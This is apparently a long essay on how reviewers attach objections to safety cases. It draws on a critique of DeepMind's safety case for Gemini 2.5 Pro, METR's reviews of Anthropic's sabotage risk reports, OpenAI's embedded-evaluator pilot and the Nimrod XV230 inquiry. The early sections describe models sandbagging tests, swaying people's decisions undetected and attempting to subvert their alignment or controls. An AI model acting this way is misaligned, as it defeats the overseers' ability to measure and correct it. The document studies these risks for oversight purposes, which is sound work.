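D1.1-1 is the objection that a model with stealth but no situational awareness could still cause severe harm, since people might simply give it the information it would otherwise have to work out. D1.1-2 is the reverse, that a model with awareness but no stealth could cause harm too, for instance if the people around it approved of what it was doing. If both objections are right, the most that DeepMind can say is that severe harm requires at least one of the abilities:

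H ⊃ (S ∨ A)

To rule out H, DeepMind would then have to show that the model lacks both:

¬S ∧ ¬A

The reviewers therefore recommend changing the "or" to an "and". The defeaters are numbered to match C1.1, but the "or" is in the other branch, in the argument for C1.2, so a reader who looked only at C1.1 would miss half of the repair.

Changing the "or" to an "and" would make the argument harder to support, because DeepMind would need both sets of tests to reach its conclusion instead of either one. The reviewers thought that each set gave only weak support for the claim that the model would lack the ability in real use.

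Even the "and" may not be enough to support C1 as worded. Some of the reviewers' scenarios for how an internally deployed model could cause severe harm began with an employee's mistake and required neither ability, so showing that the model lacks both would not rule them out. Narrowing C1 to scheming would exclude the scenarios that are pure accidents, but it would also remove part of D1.1-2, because a model that acts openly with people's approval isn't scheming. DeepMind would therefore do well to settle D1-1 before it repairs C1.1.

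### Testing the model without the rest of the system

D1.2.1.1-2 is about DeepMind testing the model mainly in isolation. A model in use works alongside other software and people, which can affect how stealthy the whole system is. The reviewers suggest testing the deployed system or limiting the claim to what DeepMind tested.

This objection has a clear target because DeepMind wrote the inference from its tests to the real world as a separate claim, C1.2.1.1. The reviewers could therefore dispute that claim while accepting every test score.

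The problem affects more than one claim, however. D1.1-3 and D1.1.2-2 concern information or access that a model could get from its surroundings, and D1.2.2.1-2 partly concerns awareness that a model could build up over several sessions. All of these doubts arise from the difference between a model and the system around it. DeepMind could answer D1.2.1.1-2 with better stealth tests but would still have to address the other three.

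### One doubt about both sets of tests

D1.2.1.2-1 and D1.2.2.2-1 are the same doubt about different results: a model may do badly on a test even though it is capable of doing better. The testers may not have found the best way to get it to perform, or the model may have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). In either case, a low score shows only the least that the model can do.

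C1.2 joins the stealth and awareness tests with "or", so either set would be enough alone. The possibility of sandbagging casts doubt on both sets, so their support is less diverse than it looks. This doubt affects six claims: C1.2.1.2 and C1.2.1 on stealth, C1.2.2.2 and C1.2.2 on awareness, and C1.2 and C1 above them. DeepMind also can't dismiss sandbagging by citing the low awareness scores, because a sandbagging model could have produced those scores too.

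DeepMind had raised this doubt itself. It said the defeaters it had found were important, but it expected the safety case to hold in the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind had accepted the defeaters as residual doubts. They objected that DeepMind had not estimated the risks or explained why they were acceptable, and that the case was therefore incomplete by the standards of Assurance 2.0.

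### Findings that have no number

Three of the reviewers' main findings are about things missing from the safety case, and none has a claim's number.

**DeepMind gave no model of the system.** It did not specify whether its claim was about the language model alone or also about the tools, memory, monitoring and people around it. The reviewers drew up their own model with eleven components, and DeepMind's tests covered one of them. The reviewers also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people use.

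**The safety case's purpose was unclear.** The model card, a summary that Google published with Gemini 2.5 Pro, cites the safety case, but DeepMind's framework for managing severe risks describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers listed 14 purposes DeepMind might have had, from supporting a decision to deploy the model to heading off regulation. They chose to judge the case by the standards for a deployment decision. If DeepMind intended the case only as research, many of their criticisms are about work DeepMind never set out to do.

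The safety case included no process assurance, which is evidence about how an organisation works, such as how it controls changes to its models and checks its testing software. DeepMind relied almost entirely on test results.

The reviewers also found no definition of severe harm, so they defined it as a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. DeepMind also gave no measurable condition for when the case would expire. It limited the case to models released within about four months, but AI companies constantly try to improve the planning and awareness that models lack according to the case, because these abilities make models more useful.

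### The three counter-cases

The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases. A counter-case is a structured argument that a safety case has not established its conclusion. It does not have to show that the system is dangerous, and any one of its points can succeed alone.

The table lists the main points of each. The reviewers did not attach these points to individual claims, so the last column gives the closest target.

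| Counter-case | Point | Closest target |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind relied too much on tests | The model may have been sandbagging | C1.2.1.2 and C1.2.2.2 |
| | Nine of the eleven awareness tests check the same ability | C1.2.2.1 |
| | Only two of the five stealth tests give meaningful support | C1.2.1.1 |
| | The tests record what a model does, which may not reveal what it is aware of | C1.2.2.1 |
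| | Such tests cannot show that failures are rare enough | The inferences from the tests to C1.2.1 and C1.2.2 |
| | DeepMind never argued that tests of behaviour are sufficient evidence | The same inferences |
| DeepMind relied too much on human oversight | It did not specify the oversight | Missing context for C1 |
| | Ordinary oversight has failed to stop people from causing severe harm | C1.1.1.2 |
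| | Models differ from people in speed, scale and ability | C1.1.1.1 |
| | Oversight of models is likely to be weaker in practice | C1.1.1.3 |
| | Overseers tire and trust automation too much | C1.1.1.2 |
| DeepMind assured only the product | A later version may differ from the one it tested | Missing context for C1 |
| | Nobody independent had checked the testing software | C1.2.1.2 and C1.2.2.2 |
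| | Commercial pressure could weaken oversight | C1.1.1.3 |
| | There was no evidence of staff competence or a safety culture | None |

Ten of the 15 points challenge existing claims and two challenge inferences. Two more are about context that DeepMind should have attached to C1. Only the point about competence and culture has no obvious target, although it could lead a reader to doubt almost anything in the case.

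The points about inferences come from safety engineering. For systems that could cause severe harm, engineers typically have to show that the probability of failure is around one in a billion. According to the reviewers, no known method can show this by external testing alone. More tests of the same kind would not answer this objection, so it applies to the inference rather than to any particular test result.

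Evidence from one branch can also count against the other. In one of DeepMind's stealth tests, models swayed people's decisions without being detected 35–56% of the time. The reviewers cite this result as evidence against DeepMind's reliance on human oversight.

The reviewers give two main examples to show that ordinary oversight can fail. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million within 45 minutes. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike crash meets the threshold and contradicts C1.1.1.2 as worded, but it was an accident, so it's weaker evidence about how much stealth a deliberate saboteur would need.

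Neither example appears in the list of 20 defeaters. The list's only objection to C1.1.1.2 is that DeepMind did not provide evidence for it, which undercuts the claim but doesn't rebut it. Someone who read only the list would miss the more direct challenge that the examples pose. The reviewers also drew detailed diagrams for two of the counter-cases but left them out to save space.

### What the first reading caught

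Before the structured analysis began, the reviewers had noticed many of the problems they later described in detail. Those with more experience of AI, AI testing and safety engineering noticed more of them. The reviewers' combined notes showed clearly that the safety case was incomplete. They say that if they had been in closer contact with DeepMind, they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before doing anything else.

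The team had studied CAE and Assurance 2.0 the week before, so this was not quite a test of reading without structure. The reviewers also didn't publish their early notes or count the doubts in them, so nobody can calculate what share of the final findings came from the first reading.

The structured work added detail that a safety case author could act on. It showed, for example, that most of the awareness tests were variations on one task. Checking the sources showed that DeepMind had cited one selectively. DeepMind used a paper by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann to show why situational awareness matters, but the paper also discusses failures that don't require it. The reviewers also asked how much more likely each result would be if a claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's stealth tasks, but only weak support for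 the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in deployment. They valued this exercise because it made them examine the evidence closely, though they did not find its output directly useful.

The structured work also left things out. At the end of the project, the reviewers went back to their first notes and found four significant points that they had not developed:

- DeepMind considered whether the model could scheme but not whether it was inclined to.
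- It treated the ability to scheme as all or nothing, when a model might have it in part.
- A model would not need stealth if nobody was monitoring it effectively.
- DeepMind called its argument an inability argument, but it also relied on human oversight to control the model.

The last of these could have changed how the team read the whole C1.1 branch. If the model's safety depends on oversight, DeepMind needs evidence that the oversight works, regardless of the model's test scores.

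### How METR attaches objections to prose

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several risk reports by the AI company Anthropic. These reports are in prose, so METR has to identify the claims before it can attach objections to them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR picked out 16 claims and rated each for quality of reasoning, adequacy of information and METR's own agreement. It agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two.

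METR then listed its disagreements under the claims they affected, often quoting the sentence in dispute. For example, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, partly because users could trick it into ignoring its instructions. METR replied that being easy to trick is barely any evidence about how well a model handles complex tasks. It was disputing the link between the fact and the claim, not either one on its own, and quoting the sentence identified that link without a diagram.

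METR labels each disagreement minor, significant or critical, depending on how much it affects the report's main conclusion. The DeepMind review has no such scale, so readers cannot tell from its list that D1-1 matters more than a complaint about a pass mark. However, METR's labels show only how serious an objection is for the conclusion, not which claims connect the two.

METR had difficulty with this itself. It raised as a minor issue that Anthropic had not made clear which evidence mattered most, and it asked the company to specify which evidence, if wrong, would change the conclusion. A diagram would at least have shown which claims relied on each piece of evidence.

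METR had much more access than the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case. Anthropic gave it unredacted drafts and interviews with staff, and both revised their documents during the review. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of the issues in the final version were new, so the drop doesn't show exactly how many Anthropic fixed.

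METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, again assesses the information and the reasoning separately. Anthropic's report changed during the review, so in March 2026 METR published separate reviews of the February and March versions, each with an appendix explaining how the two differed. This lets readers tell which version an objection applies to.

Two months later, METR was more critical. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 or a less capable model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The objection is to the support for the claim, so the risk could still be as low as Anthropic believed.

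### Access for outside reviewers

Outside reviewers have gained more access since the DeepMind review. In October 2026, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it would let evaluators see the information and publish their evidence and conclusions. Six METR employees took part, and Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

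Those redactions can make an evaluator's conclusions hard to check. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Outside readers can therefore see where evidence is missing but can't judge whether the missing evidence supports the conclusions.

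In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors but also thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. Access varies by assessment. In one six-week project, described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the assessors will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception.

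Apollo Research's part of the pilot is the closest to a review of numbered claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had proposed that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. At OpenAI, its team of six has four months to assess four claims about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or controls:

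1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it while in use inside the company.
4. Reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Each finding can therefore have a target from the start. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

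## Whether an objection to a whole case shows weak decomposition

A reviewer of the press argument might write that the safety case is "unconvincing as a whole" without naming a goal, inference or item of evidence. The reviewer may have been careless, or may have looked for a narrower target and found none because the author had not separated the doubtful step from the rest of the argument. If the second explanation is usually right, an objection to the whole case is a sign of weak decomposition, and an author who receives one should redraw the argument as well as answer the objection.

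The reasoning behind this diagnosis runs as follows:

1. In a well-divided case, a specific defect falls on only a few elements.
2. A competent reviewer names the narrowest target available.
3. A whole-case finding therefore suggests that no narrower target was available.
4. The usual reason is that structure is missing or the modules are tightly coupled.

Engineers and regulators have given reasons for and against these steps, though mostly while discussing something else.

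### How well each step holds up

The main reason to accept step 1 is that contracts let an author repair one module without changing the others. But Kelly also warns that one weak subsystem safety case may undermine stronger parts that depend on it. The two points are compatible because a defect located in one module can still affect others.

In the press argument, the objection that C1 describes a different press has a single target, but it could weaken all ten goals. Step 1 is therefore reasonable if "falls on" refers to targets and false if it refers to effects. A reviewer who says "this ruins the whole case" has not necessarily made a whole-case finding, because the objection has a target if they can name what ruins the case.

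Step 2 applies only to competent reviewers, and they may be scarce. In 2008 Kelly listed seven traps for safety cases, which the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* summarises for the British armed forces. One is an "imbalance of skills", in which organisations generally recognise that they need people who can write a safety case but often overlook the need for people who can criticise one.

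An objection should name the narrowest target that contains the whole fault, so even a competent reviewer will sometimes need to name a broad one. Suppose an inspector measured ten guards with the same faulty gauge. A reviewer could correctly object to each of the ten reports, but the author might then correct the reports and keep using the gauge.

Step 3 follows from the first two only if the reviewer has a specific defect in mind. A reviewer might instead object that the engineers wrote the case in two weeks and copied much of it from the case for an older machine. This is a reason to distrust every part of the case, however well they divided it.

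Kelly comes closest to asserting step 4. He describes four ways a divided safety case can go wrong: nobody considers how the parts interact, some parts get too much effort and others too little, two teams do the same work, or each team leaves an objective to the other. He attributes all four to a poor understanding of the case's overall structure. However, he was explaining why safety cases have gaps, not how reviewers word their findings, and he gives no data.

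In its guide for inspectors, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation instead treats significant or persistent problems with safety cases as signs of underlying problems in how organisations produce them. Hawkins also expects a better process to help more than new notations and tools. But Hawkins gives step 4 some support too, saying that authors who mix claims about risk with claims about confidence tend to produce large, rambling arguments whose central reasoning is hard to find.

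### Other causes of whole-case findings

The diagnosis is useful only if poor division causes whole-case findings more often than the alternatives do. The table lists seven other possible causes, with invented examples from the press case.

| Cause | Example | Would better division have provided a target? |
|---|---|---|
| Hasty reviewer | The reviewer read only the summary | No, the targets were already there |
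| Hidden argument | The author cites a hazard log without explaining how the controls work | Yes, if the explanation is missing; no, if nobody showed it to the reviewer |
| Wrong top claim | G1 covers operating the press, but the worst injuries happen during cleaning | No, G1 is already a target |
| Omitted branch | Nothing covers operator training | Partly |
| Shared assumption | Every protection relies on the same power supply | Yes, if the author had not written the assumption down |
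| Interaction between parts | One protection switches off another | Usually |
| Poor safety process | The analysts copied their hazard list from an older press | Rarely |

A hasty reviewer would probably make the same vague objection to a well-divided case, so their finding says almost nothing about the division.

Hidden arguments come in two kinds that need different remedies. The first is another of Kelly's seven traps, a diagram containing the claim that "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and a reference to the hazard log. If the log contains 200 hazards, a reviewer who doubts the protection against any of them has only one link to challenge. Giving each serious hazard its own goal would help. The Office for Nuclear Regulation describes the second kind, in which every expected part is present but no "route map" shows how the parts fit together. In that case, the author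 may need only a better guide to the existing argument.

When a case argues for the wrong top claim, dividing it more finely adds support for a claim that nobody needed. The Office for Nuclear Regulation has seen cases that were technically correct but unsuited to the circumstances, sometimes because the organisation was short of time. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, reports advice from Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid. No system is absolutely safe, so they wanted authors to argue that "the risks are controlled" and to point out where the system still needs work. A reviewer who disagrees with the top claim can name it in the objection, as the outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case did.

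An objection that the case omits a branch is harder to classify. The Office for Nuclear Regulation gives the example of a safety case that does not consider whether a facility's service supplies are adequate. A reviewer can direct this objection at the inference that joins the existing branches, or rebut a claim of completeness if the author wrote one. In the press argument, however, the objection about operator training has no convenient target in GSN, so a reviewer might object to the whole case. A clearer division at the top would have helped, although no division can include a hazard that nobody has thought of.

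A shared assumption can do so much damage that the reviewer is right to doubt the whole conclusion. Suppose three protections each fail on 1 demand in 100. If they fail independently, all three fail together on 1 demand in 1,000,000. Now suppose they share a power supply that the author assumed would always work, but which fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and disables all three. With p for the chance that every protection fails on a given demand:

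p = 0.001 + (0.999 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.001

The press is now about 1,000 times more likely to have no protection when someone needs it. These figures are invented, but nuclear inspectors see the same pattern. In one of the Office for Nuclear Regulation's examples, an early section assumes that two safety systems are far enough apart for fire safety, and later sections treat this as established. If the author had recorded the assumption once, at the highest point where it applied, a reviewer could have aimed the objection at that one place, though it would have weakened the case just as much.

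Interactions fit step 4 better than any other cause in the table. For instance, analysts may treat an earthquake and a tsunami as separate hazards even though an earthquake can cause a tsunami. Each analysis could be correct and the plant could still be unprotected against both at once. Adding a claim about combined hazards would give this objection a target. But the coupling may be in the plant itself, in which case redrawing the argument cannot remove it.

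A poor safety process can affect every part of a case without being visible in any one of them. The Office for Nuclear Regulation warns of a "good news culture" in which expert judgement usually supports the author's claims and seldom leads to further work. Each judgement might be defensible on its own, so a reviewer has to compare many of them to see the pattern. An author could add a confidence argument with a claim about the experts' competence and independence to give the objection a target. But a team that is careless elsewhere may well write this claim carelessly too.

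### The Nimrod review

The safety case for the RAF's Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft is a hard test for the diagnosis of weak decomposition, because its critics condemned it as a whole and also found precise errors in it. On 2 September 2006, a fire on Nimrod XV230 killed 14 people during a flight over Helmand Province in Afghanistan. According to Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, the crew received two warnings, one of them for fire, within 90 seconds of refuelling in the air. The fire had started in a place they could not reach. They headed for Kandahar airfield, but the aircraft exploded at about 3,000 feet, six minutes after the first fire warning.

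The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, to investigate the wider causes, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. His executive summary, which a training company reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that a hot-air duct ignited fuel in a compartment called the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay. The fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling. The second most likely source was a leak from a fuel coupling.

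BAE Systems, a defence company, carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and the Ministry of Defence's project team carried out the third. Another company, QinetiQ, acted as independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

The safety case listed the fire hazard from the duct as H73. BAE Systems left this entry "Open", meaning the work was unfinished, and "Unclassified", meaning it had no risk rating. The ministry's project team later rated the hazard "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave says it plainly was not. According to Army Technology, the team's leader later said the team had graded an explosion in the bay "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action.

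H73 was one of many unfinished entries. BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified ("over 30%" according to the Military Aviation Authority). H73 was in both groups, and other hazards may have been too, so the share with at least one of the two problems was at least 40% but less than the sum of roughly 70%.

#### Faults with a target

The Military Aviation Authority lists several specific faults in the safety case. Most concern one statement each, so a reviewer with the right knowledge could have objected to that statement.

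| What the safety case contained | The facts | Narrowest target |
|---|---|---|
| A rating of "Tolerable" for H73 | The hazard could destroy the aircraft | The rating |
| A claim that a system would detect and suppress fire in the affected zone | There was no such system there | The claim |
| A claim that the duct was in use only during engine start | Crews routinely used it in flight, for extra air conditioning | The claim |
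| A claim that insulation kept the surface of the ducts cooler | The insulation had gaps, and some parts had none | The claim |
| A claim that couplings would leak once in a million flying hours | In 1988 couplings were leaking about 30 times a year | The claim, and the evidence for it |
| Nothing about fuel released by a valve just in front of the bay | Fuel could run back along the aircraft and enter the bay | The inference from the listed hazards to safety |

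The case already contained something precise to challenge for each of the first five faults. Dividing it further would not have made the false claim about fire suppression any easier to identify, because finding the error required someone to look inside the aircraft.

Dividing the case might have helped the claim about the duct reach someone who knew it was false. Hawkins recommends marking the claims that depend on how people operate a system, so that the operators can concentrate on that part of the case. An RAF engineer who saw "in use only during engine start" on a short list of such claims would probably have corrected it. But the engineers at the Nimrods' home base took no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

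The valve would have been harder to cover. The Military Aviation Authority considers it at least as likely as not that no component failed. In that case, the valve released fuel as designed, the duct was hot as designed, and they were too close together. Dividing the case by aircraft system would have separated the valve, in the fuel system, from the duct, in the hot-air system. Dividing it by compartment would have grouped neighbouring equipment, but the valve was just outside the bay. The case would also have needed a claim that fuel could not pass from one compartment to another. RAF engineers could have rebutted that claim, because the RAF had already seen fuel leave the valve during refuelling and re-enter the aircraft further back.

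#### Faults without a target

Haddon-Cave also called the entire exercise "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems rushed the work and, according to Haddon-Cave, deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left open. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

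None of these criticisms is specific to a single entry. The Nimrod's record mattered less as a premise than as a reason not to look very hard. An author could have listed "30 years of flying show that the design is safe" as an assumption for a reviewer to attack, but deleting it from the document would not have stopped people from believing it.

The unfinished hazards are a mixture of both kinds. A reviewer could trace each one to its own entry, but the finding that 40% were open is about the exercise as a whole. A structured argument with a goal for each hazard would have shown many unsupported goals. Software could have listed them in seconds, though someone would still have had to read the list before signing.

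Some of Haddon-Cave's criticisms do concern structure. Military safety cases in general gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, which made the important arguments hard to find. People could get full access to the Nimrod case at only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site. But Haddon-Cave does not propose more diagrams as the solution, having seen GSN drawings that were yards long. He also warns that GSN can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because it starts from the conclusion that the system is safe. He confuses GSN with fault tree analysis here, but the danger he describes is real.

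The Nimrod review counts against steps 3 and 4. The critics used the narrower targets available to them, but their criticism of the whole was still justified because the separate errors had a common cause in how people did the work. The review was unusual, though, because Haddon-Cave had two years, a team and knowledge of the accident, and his task was to look for broader causes. A reviewer with a week and a draft safety case might object to the whole for more mundane reasons.

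### How much a whole-case finding should change the estimate

A whole-case finding can still be some evidence that the case was divided poorly, even if such findings often have other causes. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often they occur in badly divided cases than in well-divided ones. The numbers below are invented.

Let B mean that a case is badly divided and W that a review of it produces a whole-case finding. Suppose W happens in 60% of badly divided cases and 20% of well-divided ones, and that before the review the author thinks B is as likely as not. By Bayes' rule:

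P(B | W) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.3 / 0.4 = 75%

The finding raises the probability of poor division from 50% to 75%. A review without a whole-case finding would lower it to 33%.

Suppose some reviewers are careless and make whole-case findings in 80% of the cases they see, however well the author divided each case. If the author cannot tell which kind of reviewer wrote the finding, the result changes as follows.

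| Share of careless reviewers | Whole-case findings in badly divided cases | Whole-case findings in well-divided cases | Probability of poor division after the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| 20% | 64% | 32% | 67% |
| 50% | 70% | 50% | 58% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% | 50% |

If all the reviewers are careless, the finding doesn't change the probability that a case is badly divided. The starting estimate also matters. If only 20% of cases are badly divided, a finding from a careful reviewer raises the probability to 43%, so the case is still more likely to be well divided. If half the reviewers are also careless, the finding raises the probability from 20% to only 26%.

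Asking a reviewer why they objected to the whole case is usually more useful than getting a second opinion. If a second careful reviewer independently made a whole-case finding, the probability in the first example would rise from 75% to 90%. But if the top claim is wrong, both reviewers may object for that reason, and the second finding adds little.

Real figures would be hard to get. Greenwell and colleagues counted the fallacies in three safety cases, and Yu and colleagues rated reviews by language models, but neither team tested whether badly divided cases attract more whole-case findings. Habli and colleagues point out that little research evaluates safety case methods. A study of this association may exist, but the main published work on reviewing safety cases does not include the figures that the calculation needs.

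Habli and colleagues recommend testing rival explanations against each other, and researchers could do that here. They could write the same argument twice, once well divided and once badly, plant the same faults in both, and give each version to different reviewers. If step 4 is right, reviewers should make more whole-case findings about the badly divided version. To test the rival explanation, researchers could compare similarly structured cases from well-run and badly run teams. This second comparison would be harder, because companies are unlikely to pay for the same safety case twice, and cases for different systems differ in many other ways.

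### Questions for sorting a whole-case finding

Until such figures exist, the author has to find the cause of each whole-case finding. The following order starts with questions the author can answer through a conversation and leaves those that might require a new argument until later.

1. **What would the reviewer need to see to withdraw the objection?** If they cannot answer, the author should ask for a specific defect or a pattern of defects. If they can, the answer often contains the target.
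2. **Could the reviewer find and read the relevant argument?** If not, the author should provide it and ask the reviewer to look again.
3. **Would the objection remain if every supporting claim were true?** If so, either the top claim is wrong or the support beneath it is incomplete. The author should reword the claim or add the missing branch.
4. **Do several branches rely on the statement that the reviewer doubts?** If so, the author should record it once as an assumption, or as a claim with its own evidence, and trace what depends on it.
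5. **Does the problem appear only when two or more parts are considered together?** The target is then a claim about interactions or the inference that joins the parts.
6. **Does the same kind of mistake occur in parts that the reviewer did not mention?** If so, someone has to correct the way the organisation produces the case.
7. **Is there still a specific defect with no element or link to point to?** The division is then at fault, and the author should add the missing step or move a boundary.

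Suppose a reviewer writes that the press case "relies too much on everything going right". Asked what would change their mind, the reviewer says they want proof that the cage's interlock, the light curtain and the brake would not all stop working in a power cut. They have read the full argument, and they would drop the objection if the claims about the three protections held during a power cut. At question 4, the author identifies the problem as a shared assumption about the power supply. If the case already recorded that assumption, the reviewer overlooked an available target. If it did not, the finding is evidence of missing structure, even though the author never reached question 7.

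Question 6 is worth asking even when an earlier one has produced a target, because an objection can be specific and also be one instance of a general fault. A small random sample may be enough to answer it. With 40% of the Nimrod hazards open, the chance that ten entries chosen at random would include no open hazard was at most:

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%

A reviewer who picked ten entries would almost certainly have found that the safety case was unfinished, but could easily have missed a rarer fault. If only 5% of the entries had a particular mistake, the reviewer would miss it about 60% of the time.

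### When local repairs leave the fault in place

An organisation that insists on a precise target for every objection may overlook a fault that cannot be traced to one part of the case. The Office for Nuclear Regulation has found that companies assemble large safety cases from many documents, have each one reviewed and approved separately, and assume that the whole case is fit for purpose once every document is signed. A reviewer of one document may have neither the authority nor the material to say that the whole case is inadequate.

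Changes can build up in the same way. The Office for Nuclear Regulation also finds that safety cases give too little attention to the combined effect of modifications. Suppose the press stops 0.1 seconds sooner than it needs to, and the plant makes four changes that each add 0.03 seconds to its stopping time. A reviewer who considers each change alone could approve all four, because 0.03 is well below 0.1. Together they add 0.12 seconds, and the press no longer stops in time.

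Auditors, too, may look only for local faults. Haddon-Cave quotes evidence that Major Holden, a former railway inspector, gave to the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. Holden complained that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what happened on the ground, and that they seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

If a reviewer of the Nimrod case had objected only to H73, the project team might have corrected that rating and closed the finding. This could have saved XV230, but the false claims about fire suppression and fuel leaks might have stayed in the case, along with the habits that produced them. The reviewer would have done better to record two findings, one about H73 and another that many hazards were open or unclassified, which suggested a fault in how the companies and the ministry were doing the work. The second finding would go to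 the managers responsible for that work, who would have to keep it open until a fresh sample of entries showed that the problem was gone.
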